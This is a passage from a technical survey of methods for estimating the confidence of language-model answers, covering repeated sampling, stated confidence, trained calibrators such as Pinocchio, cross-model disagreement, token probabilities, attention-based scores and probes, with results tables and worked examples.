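The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities averaged 0.05, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms. Ye and colleagues conclude that the approximation is of high quality. It is good on average, but an 80–20 split and a 50–50 split also have a divergence of 0.05, so the estimates for individual questions could still differ noticeably.

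Sampling fifty answers is also impractical for most monitors. If an option has a true probability of 0.7, its frequency among 50 independent answers has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With ten answers, the standard error is 14 points, so a 7 to 3 split is not strong evidence that the model prefers the more common answer.

Free text is harder, because the correct answer may not appear in the sample. Ye and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from seven open models and again aimed for 90% coverage. All seven fell short, with coverage ranging from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B.

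## Can the model, or a second model, be asked instead?

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for every answer, whereas asking the model how confident it is takes only a few extra tokens. The resulting score, called verbalized confidence, needs no labels and works with any open or closed model. A second model can also judge the answer, although it usually needs training first.

### Ways of asking for confidence

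Wang and Zhang describe several ways to ask a model for its confidence. In the simplest, the model gives an answer, often after reasoning step by step, then states the probability that it is right. Another method, TopK, asks for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply "Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.4". Naming rival answers can reduce overconfidence, but the confidences don't have to add up to 1.

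The verbalized probability distribution adds that requirement. For open questions, it also includes the option "none of the above". If a model replies "Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05, none of the above 0.10", it is giving a 10% probability that the right answer is missing from its list.

Software can also estimate confidence from hedging words, for example by mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3. But someone has to choose these values, fit them to a small labelled dataset, or have another model judge each phrase in context.

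### A learned way of speaking

A stated confidence is generated text, just like the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication, which would make it sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

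Some evidence fits this explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, using preregistered analyses. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Their confidence therefore changed less than the difficulty did, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

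The models also rounded their numbers as people do, often to the nearest 5%. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that training on human preferences adds to the overconfidence, if people prefer confident answers.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the type of question. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from US life tables, and compared five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, with six ordinary chat models.

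| Result on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, had the weakest results. Its overconfidence grew by about 10 points for every 10-point drop in the best achievable probability, as would happen if its confidence never changed.

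The reasoning models' results are impressive, but LifeEval makes difficulty easy to see, because guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than guessing it to within 20. A monitor usually has to find wrong answers among questions that give no such clue. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning and chat models differ in other ways, such as size and release date, and the researchers asked the chat models to reason step by step too.

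Results on programming tasks are worse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models' stated confidence on code clusters around the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training that explicitly rewarded calibration. This clustering limits how well a score can rank answers. If 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers have a stated confidence of 95%, then 64% of the right-wrong pairs that AUROC compares are ties.

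Training can still help considerably. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it reduced a model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating 36% confidence would have scored about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must also have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The paper concludes that the signal already existed inside the model and that training improved how the model put it into words. But outsiders generally cannot train a closed model this way, so they depend on its provider to do it.

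### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Hybrid metrics combine what a model states about its answer with how often it repeats that answer. BSDetector first measures how well an answer agrees with other sampled answers. It then asks the model whether the answer is correct and converts "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" into 1, 0.5 and 0. According to Wang and Zhang, the final confidence is

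0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-assessment

If agreement is 0.6, confidence is 0.72 when the model labels its answer correct and 0.42 when it labels the answer incorrect. If every sampled answer agrees, confidence can't fall below 0.7, even when the model labels the answer incorrect, so an error repeated in every sample still gets fairly high confidence.

A model may also express high confidence in several answers that cannot all be true, and DiNCo corrects for this. It collects candidate answers with a stated confidence for each and selects the one with the highest confidence. If the confidences for that answer and its rivals add up to more than 1, it divides the selected answer's confidence by the total. For example, if a model gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.6, the normalized confidence in "Canberra" is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The final score averages this number with the agreement between sampled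 answers, so an agreement of 0.8 would give 0.7.

An entailment model gives less weight to rivals that don't contradict the selected answer or that repeat another rival. Without the adjustment for repeats, listing both "Sydney" and "the city of Sydney" at 0.6 each would reduce the normalized confidence from 0.6 to 0.43.

Another hybrid, SteerConf, asks the same question with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors, one that falls when the confidence varies across prompts and one that falls when the answer does. If three prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two of the three answers match, the score is 0.8 × 0.91 × 0.67 = 0.48.

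These hybrids need no training on the target model, so they work on closed models. But they require most of the computation that repeated sampling does, and their designers choose the weights, which may suit some tasks better than others.

### External calibrators

APRICOT, an early external calibrator, predicts whether an answer is correct using only the question and the generated text. According to Wang and Zhang, it groups similar questions and uses the share of correct answers in each group as the training target. If a model answered 40 of 50 similar questions correctly, the calibrator learns to predict 0.8 for each of them.

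APRICOT trains a calibrator for one target model. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, train a single calibrator for many. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads text and images. Its prompt contains the question, the response, any images and, optionally, the names of the benchmark and the target model. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes" as the options. The software then applies the softmax function to the logits of just those two options:

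P(correct) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_no) + exp(z_yes))

If the logit for "yes" is 2 and the logit for "no" is 1, the result is 0.73. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds on one graphics processor and needs no further requests to the target model.

The training data were 32,419 responses from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers used 20 benchmarks, nine with text only and eleven with images. Strong models make few mistakes on easy benchmarks, so the researchers favored benchmarks where these models answer 20% to 80% of questions correctly. Software graded the responses on 15 benchmarks by matching answers, and GPT-5-mini graded the rest. All responses to a question went into either the training set or the test set, so the calibrator could not memorize the answers to test questions.

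The table shows results on 1,953 test responses. Platt scaling, used in one row, fits an S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to success rates.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Verbalized confidence with Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Verbalized confidence and response length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
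| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling gave verbalized confidence a lower calibration error than Pinocchio's, but it could not improve the ranking. The poor result for GPT-5-mini suggests that a second opinion alone is not enough and that the training made the difference. However, Hayes and colleagues break down the baseline results only for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so the table shows little about how well the newest models state their confidence.

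Pinocchio works on any model whose text is available, but it needs graded responses for training, so it isn't data-independent. It is also given the benchmark's name, which weakens its claim to be task-agnostic. Removing the names of both the benchmark and the target model lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark's name. Real requests don't come with a benchmark name, so 0.813 is the more realistic figure for a monitor.

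### Does the calibrator read the answer?

A calibrator could score well just by recognizing hard questions. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some of the seven models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. A calibrator that ignored the answers would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio averaged 0.726, so it uses the answers, but its higher overall AUROC of 0.863 suggests that recognizing hard questions also helps.

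The researchers also removed hedging words such as "maybe" from the responses, and in another test added them. Neither change lowered the AUROC by more than 0.02, but leaving the question blank lowered it to 0.805. The calibrator therefore responds to more than a cautious tone, but the tests do not show which features of an answer matter most.

The AUROC varied widely across benchmarks. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning, but 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.557 on the image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. When Hayes and colleagues scored individual reasoning steps, the AUROC was only 0.53. A monitor for agents may therefore need another method to find the step where a plan went wrong.

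In a simulated workflow, the system accepted the most confident responses and held back the rest. It could accept 27% to 35% of responses, depending on the target model, with 90% of those correct. In another simulation, reviewers checked the least confident responses first and had to check 79% of all responses to bring the system's accuracy to 95%. Hayes and colleagues report that reviewers working in random order would have to check every response. But about 53% of the responses were already correct, so they should need to check only about 89% if they correct every error they see. Checking the least confident responses first therefore reduces the share of responses to check by closer to 10 percentage points than 21.

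### New models and new subjects

Pinocchio also worked on thirteen models not in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814. It ranged from 0.783 on Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the researchers had trained the calibrator. This matters for closed models because a calibrator that failed on every new release would need new labels each time.

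The variety of models in the training data mattered. A version that learned only from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and then adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Weaker models probably help because they supply more mistakes and different kinds of them, although adding models also increased the amount of training data.

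The rankings carried over to new models better than the probabilities did. On four unseen open models, the average calibration error was 0.259 before adjustment. Platt scaling with 100 labelled responses per model reduced it to 0.076, and isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it to 0.058. Collecting 100 labels is practical for many operators, though slow where failures are rare.

Generalizing to new subjects is harder than generalizing to new models. When Hayes and colleagues left out five benchmarks at a time, the AUROC was almost the same on the omitted benchmarks (0.875) as on the others (0.877), but most of the omitted benchmarks were similar to ones in the training data. When they left out whole subject areas, the AUROC fell. Adding about 100 labels from the omitted area reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 but could not restore the AUROC. The training data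 are also entirely in English and cover only tasks with gradable answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended conversations or the actions of agents.

### Sampling metrics on hard reasoning questions

Hayes and colleagues also found that metrics based on repeated answers performed near chance on hard questions. They drew ten answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model, to each of 700 questions from seven text benchmarks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, and 0.477 with 40 answers per question. The same software gave an AUROC of 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the near-chance results.

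They suggest two causes. The model may repeat the same wrong reasoning every time, so its answers agree. The entailment model that groups the answers may also fail, because it was trained on pairs of short sentences and has to compare several paragraphs of reasoning. A better way to compare answers could fix the second problem but not the first.

The target model's small size does not fully explain the result either. Semantic entropy scored 0.489 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only a quarter of the questions correctly. It scored 0.558 on Granite-4.1-30B and 0.514 on Devstral-2-24B, both open models. Token probabilities did no better on LLaMA-3.1-8B, where average log probability had an AUROC of 0.413.

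The size of Pinocchio's advantage depends on how the results are combined. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 53% of the LiveBench questions correctly but only 2% of those in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. When all 700 questions are pooled, a metric can therefore raise its AUROC by giving higher confidence to answers from the easier benchmarks. The last column below removes this effect by averaging each metric's AUROCs from the individual benchmarks.

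| Metric | All 700 questions pooled | Average over the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| Best network measure from *Generating with Confidence* | 0.553 | 0.576 |
| SPUQ | 0.482 | 0.611 |
| Conformal score from repeated answers | 0.574 | 0.632 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.745 |

Pinocchio still beats the best sampling metric, but by 0.11 instead of 0.24. SPUQ, which rewords the question, goes from below chance to clearly above it. The averages are imprecise because LLaMA-3.1-8B gave six or fewer correct answers on three of the benchmarks. Pinocchio was also trained on other questions from all seven benchmarks, while the sampling metrics were not trained. Semantic entropy's failure is the best-supported result here because it appears in both columns and on several models.

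### Reading the answer with an open model

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, use a second model's internal signals rather than its final judgment, as in Pinocchio. They give an open "tool" model the question and the closed model's answer, and record the tool model's hidden states and token probabilities. They then train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on labelled examples to predict from these signals whether the answer is correct. This resembles a probe, except that the hidden states come from a different model than the one that answered.

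The approach is possible because an answer's correctness does not depend on which model wrote it. If the tool model has relevant knowledge, the way it processes the text can help indicate whether the answer is correct, even without any access to the model that wrote it. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA, with Gemma-7B as the tool model for the two LLaMA models and LLaMA2-7B as the tool model for Gemma.

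| Target model | Verbalized confidence | Semantic entropy | Trained on a tool model's signals | Trained on the target's own signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.534 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.526 | 0.678 | 0.925 | 0.897 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.571 | 0.826 | 0.843 | 0.874 |

The tool model's signals were almost as useful as the target's own, and on LLaMA2-7B they were better. However, the targets treated as closed were actually open models of about the same size as the tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small open model can judge answers from a much more capable closed one, whose answers may rely on facts the tool hasn't learned.

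Like Pinocchio, the method needs labels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and it becomes less accurate when the task changes. When it was trained on CoQA, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.879 to 0.842 for Gemma-7B and from 0.843 to 0.813 for LLaMA3-8B. The lower LLaMA3-8B score was slightly below that of semantic entropy, which requires no training.

### Training a small model to imitate a closed one

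DisAAD avoids correctness labels by training a small proxy model to imitate the closed model. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Send the closed model 100 prompts, sample several answers to each, and keep the ten that agree best with one another.
2. Train the proxy to predict the tokens of these 1,000 answers.
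3. At the same time, train another model, called a discriminator, to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's. The proxy also learns to produce answers that the discriminator cannot identify.
4. To score a new answer, feed the closed model's text through the proxy and read the proxy's logits at each token.

The score uses the size of the logits as well as the probabilities derived from them. Logits of 10 and 9 give the same two probabilities as logits of 2 and 1, because the softmax function depends only on differences. DisAAD treats larger logits as stronger evidence. For the K tokens with the largest logits, it defines epistemic uncertainty as

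K / Σ(α + 1)

where α is the logit, or zero if the logit is negative. With two candidate tokens, this gives 0.10 for logits of 10 and 9, and 0.40 for logits of 2 and 1. DisAAD multiplies this number by a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates, then averages the products for the most uncertain tokens in the answer.

With GPT-4 as the target and a 3-billion-parameter proxy, the AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy scored 0.50, 0.66 and 0.58 on the same three sets. With LLaMA2-70B as the target, however, semantic entropy scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.658 against 0.650).

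Imitation seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. On TruthfulQA with GPT-4, the same small model scored 0.778 before training and 0.808 afterwards. Most of the signal apparently came from having a small open model read the answer. If this result holds elsewhere, an operator could skip the training and use an off-the-shelf open model, which would satisfy all three conditions. But Cui and colleagues made this comparison only on TruthfulQA, and an untrained small model may do worse on questions that require more knowledge.

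The trained version is not strictly data-independent, because it requires training even though nobody has to grade the answers. Each closed model needs its own proxy, and a new release may require another. Half of the training prompts came from the same kinds of tasks as the tests, so the trained version may perform worse on unfamiliar requests.

### Disagreement between models

When a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, another model may still answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a metric that needs no labels or training. It uses only text, so the target can be closed. They sample answers from the target and from several other models, and compute three numbers:

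- Aleatoric uncertainty is the degree measure, or 1 minus the average similarity among the target's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's answers and those of the other models.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the target always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, while three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney". If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, aleatoric uncertainty is 0, while total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.75. The paper recommends total uncertainty as the score, which is essentially how much the target disagrees with the other models.

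They tested the metric on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from the target alone. Average AUROC improved on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.14 on CoQA. When they used only the difference that they call epistemic uncertainty to decide which answers to withhold, it did worse than the target's own consistency on seven of the ten tasks.

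For the two closed models tested, the AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 0.58 is too weak to support much selective answering.

Other models can be useful even when they are smaller than the target. With Mistral-7B as the target, even a single model less than half its size improved the AUROC. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue et al., 2025) also compares the target's answer with a second model's. According to Wang and Zhang, Xue and colleagues found that even a weaker second model adds useful information.

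The two papers differ on when to consult a second model. Xue and colleagues do so only when the target's own answers show intermediate disagreement, which limits the number of extra requests. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this misses the most confident mistakes. Among the 5% of cases where the target's answers agreed most, wrong answers still had noticeably higher epistemic uncertainty than correct ones. This is a strong reason for a safety monitor to consult a second model even when the target's answers are consistent, at least before an action that would be hard to undo.

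Disagreement is a poor sign of error when many answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of an article may have little in common, and the metric did worst on tasks like this. The metric can also flag a correct answer that the other models are unable to produce, which is a particular concern when small open models are used to check a much stronger closed one.

Shared errors are harder to detect. If all five models answer "Sydney", total uncertainty is zero and the monitor gives no warning. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the metric can underestimate uncertainty when the models have similar training data or designs. They chose models from different companies to increase variety, but such models probably still learned from much of the same text and may share misconceptions.

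## What do token probabilities and hidden states add?

Token probabilities can indicate a model's uncertainty from a single answer, without the extra requests that repeated sampling needs. Open models also expose hidden states and attention weights, which contain more information.

### The probability of an answer

The simplest grey-box metric is the log probability of the whole answer:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

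Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log probability is −0.22 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.02.

The raw score is biased against long answers, so the length-normalized score divides it by the number of tokens. For this answer, the result is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of exp(−0.34) = 0.71.

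| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Three tokens at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Ten tokens at 0.9 each | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The raw score ranks a one-token guess above a ten-token answer the model was fairly sure of, and normalizing reverses the order. But normalizing can also hide uncertainty about an important token. In the last row, the token at 0.2 might be the name the question asked for, and the nine easy tokens nearly cancel out its effect on the score.

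One remedy is to score only the tokens that state the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to pick out the exact answer within each response, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the average logit over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the lowest logit within the exact answer.

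Predictive entropy measures the spread over all possible answers instead of scoring one:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Software usually estimates predictive entropy by sampling some answers and averaging their negative log probabilities, because nobody can list every possible answer. Unlike semantic entropy, predictive entropy counts different wordings of the same answer separately. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested both approaches on five open models and three sets of questions. Predictive entropy from ten answers had an average AUROC of 0.60, while the raw log probability of the single most probable answer had 0.715. The length-normalized version had 0.646.

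Their own metric uses only the K most probable answers. Every other answer has a probability of at most p_K, the lowest of the K, so its negative log probability is at least −log p_K. This gives a lower bound on the entropy:

H ≥ −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p_K)

where the sum covers the K answers. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and a third has 0.1, the bound with K = 2 is 0.80, and the true entropy is 0.94. As an uncertainty metric, the bound averaged 0.739. But Nguyen and colleagues tuned the cut-off for improbable answers on about 100 validation questions for each model and dataset. The gain of 0.024 over the single most probable answer therefore came at the price of data independence.

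### Asking for a verdict and reading its probability

P(True) avoids the length problem by using the probability of one token. The software shows the model a question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability of "True". This takes one short extra pass through the model. Some versions also put graded examples in the prompt.

Results for P(True) vary widely. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that it ranked answers better than raw or normalized probability in all twelve comparisons, and much better than confidence stated in words. Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, but only 0.45 on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in interpreting pronouns. The results may differ partly because *Inside-Out* compared different answers to the same question, so it did not matter if a model said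 "True" more readily on some topics than others. That tendency does matter for a monitor, which has to compare answers to different questions.

### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, designed a training-free metric with no task-specific parts that, unlike semantic entropy, scores each answer separately and allows degrees of similarity. It measures how much of the model's probability lies close in meaning to the answer:

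1. Generate about ten distinct reference answers to the same question and record their length-normalized probabilities.
2. Use an entailment model to compare the target answer with each reference. Their similarity is the probability of entailment plus half the probability of a neutral relation.
3. Average the similarities, weighting each reference by its probability.

Suppose the references are "Canberra" with a weight of 0.6, "Sydney" with 0.3 and "a city in Australia" with 0.1. If the last one is neutral to both names, it adds half its weight to each, so "Canberra" has a density of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and "Sydney" has 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35.

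Semantic density had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 26 of 28 combinations of seven open models and four question sets. It averaged 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the degree measure from *Generating with Confidence* and 0.62 for semantic entropy. The test favored metrics that score individual answers, because every distinct answer among the ten counted as a target. When Nguyen and colleagues scored only the most probable answer, semantic density had a smaller lead over the degree measure, 0.709 to 0.695.

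The metric needs the token probabilities of every reference answer, but not hidden states. Qiu and Miikkulainen generated the references with diverse beam search, which runs several searches in parallel and pushes them toward different answers. A user who cannot control decoding would have to sample normally and discard duplicates. Four references worked almost as well as ten in most cases.

Semantic density also has a text-only variant that replaces the probabilities with the frequency of each answer. This variant is in effect the average similarity between one answer and the samples, which is nearly the same as the degree measure's confidence score. Users of closed models can therefore already compute a close approximation of semantic density. In the original test, using the approximation would have lowered AUROC by about 0.035.

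### Attention to the previous token

RAUQ gets its score from a model's attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads. For every new token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it can draw on, which set how much information it takes from each. In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed that a few heads usually give a high weight to the previous token, and that this weight tends to drop when the model makes a factual error. For example, when asked what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VII, Llama-3.1-8B answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the previous token fell sharply at "falcon".

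The method works on a single answer:

1. In each of the middle layers, select the head that gives the previous token the most attention on average.
2. Set the first token's confidence c₁ to its probability. For each later token, compute cₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)aₜcₜ₋₁, where pₜ is the token's probability and aₜ is the head's attention to the previous token.
3. Average −log cₜ over the tokens, and take the highest result among the layers.

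The second step lowers a token's confidence when it follows an uncertain token, even if its own probability is high. For the three-token answer above, with α = 0.2 and attention of 0.6 at both later tokens, the confidences are 0.80, 0.48 and 0.41, and the uncertainty is 0.61. If attention at the third token falls to 0.1, that token's confidence drops to 0.22 and the uncertainty rises to 0.82, although the token probabilities have not changed.

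Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other metrics on four open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio averaged over the four models, calculated for withholding up to half of the answers.

| Metric | Questions (7 datasets) | Summaries (3) | Translation (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Log probability | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
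| Length-normalized log probability | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.41 |
| Semantic density | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| EigenScore (hidden states) | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, while semantic entropy added 450%. RAUQ's large lead on summaries comes almost entirely from one dataset, XSum, where its average ratio was 0.65, compared with 0.07 for plain log probability. On SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, log probability was better on all four models. On XSum, length-normalized log probability also had a ratio of −0.95 with Gemma-2-9B, which means it ranked the summaries almost exactly backwards. Doubt about facts is unlikely to cause that. Repetitive text might, because it is easy to predict but makes a poor summary.

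RAUQ needs no labels for a new dataset, but as tested it isn't strictly task-agnostic. The researchers set α to 0 for summarization, which removes token probabilities after the first token, and to 0.2 for all other tasks. They chose these values using a small sample of other data. A monitor that handles mixed requests would have to detect summarization or use one compromise value for every task.

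### Hidden states without training

EigenScore, the metric behind INSIDE, computes the covariance matrix of several answers' hidden states. The matrix's eigenvalues are larger when the hidden states are more spread out. EigenScore doesn't need an entailment model, but it did worse than simple word overlap in all three columns of the table, so access to a model's hidden states does not guarantee a better metric.

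Other uncertainty scores use a single answer. One in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tracks how hidden states change across layers and tokens. For Gemma4-4B, its AUROC was 0.70 on questions about news articles but 0.37 on questions about medical records. For Qwen3.5-4B, its AUROC on the medical questions was 0.72, so the poor result may be specific to Gemma4-4B.

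Their own metric, Logit Magnitude, adds up the largest positive logits at each token and averages the highest totals. With Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, its AUROC was 0.793, and 0.791 when generation stopped after an average of 16 tokens instead of 19. Like DisAAD, it needs raw logits rather than log probabilities, but it treats large logits as a sign of uncertainty, while DisAAD treats them as strong evidence. Which interpretation is right may depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues report that Logit Magnitude failed for Llama 3 on the medical questions, which they attribute to poorly calibrated logits.

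### Probes

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight learned from labelled answers and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

It needs only one answer and almost no computation. The developer must choose a layer and a token position, and Orgad and colleagues showed that the position matters a lot. The table gives their AUROCs for two open models.

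| Method | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

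The probe at the exact answer is best everywhere, though on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B it leads the lowest logit by only 0.04.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

These probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between ten datasets, most still had an AUROC above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest logit, which needs no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. These results overstate how well the probes would work without labels, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal, and an operator without labels would not know to reverse it.

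Vazhentsev and colleagues found that other trained detectors performed much worse on Llama-3.1-8B when trained on all the datasets except the one used for testing than when trained on that dataset. The figures are average prediction rejection ratios over ten datasets.

| Detector | Trained on the test dataset | Test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| MIND (hidden states) | 0.45 | 0.19 |
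| Sheeps (hidden states) | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Lookback Lens (attention) | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| TAD (attention) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| RAUQ, no training | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Log probability, no training | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On unfamiliar data, plain log probability beat every trained detector. An operator who cannot predict which tasks the model will be given therefore has good reason to prefer log probability to a probe, even with full access to the model.

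A different training target makes probes more robust. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the entropy, and separated high from low at the threshold that gave the two most compact groups. The trained probe estimates semantic entropy from one answer, or even from the last token of the question before the model has written anything.

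On familiar tasks, these probes performed about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar tasks with short answers, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. With longer answers, the advantage was 0.02 for Llama-2-70B and 0.06 for Llama-3-70B. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than the correctness of its answers, which depends on facts outside the model.

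Training the probes requires no graded answers, but it does require a set of questions and ten samples for each. The probes also remained less accurate than semantic entropy on unfamiliar tasks. Because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, they probably also miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

### Correct answers that the model does not give

Some experiments suggest that hidden states contain knowledge missing from the output. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose one. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model had no consistent preference for the correct answer. Accuracy hardly changed where the model was already mostly right.

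Gekhman and colleagues designed a stricter test. For each question, they define K as the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internals has a higher average K than every score that uses only its token probabilities. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They compared a linear probe with raw probability, normalized probability and P(True).

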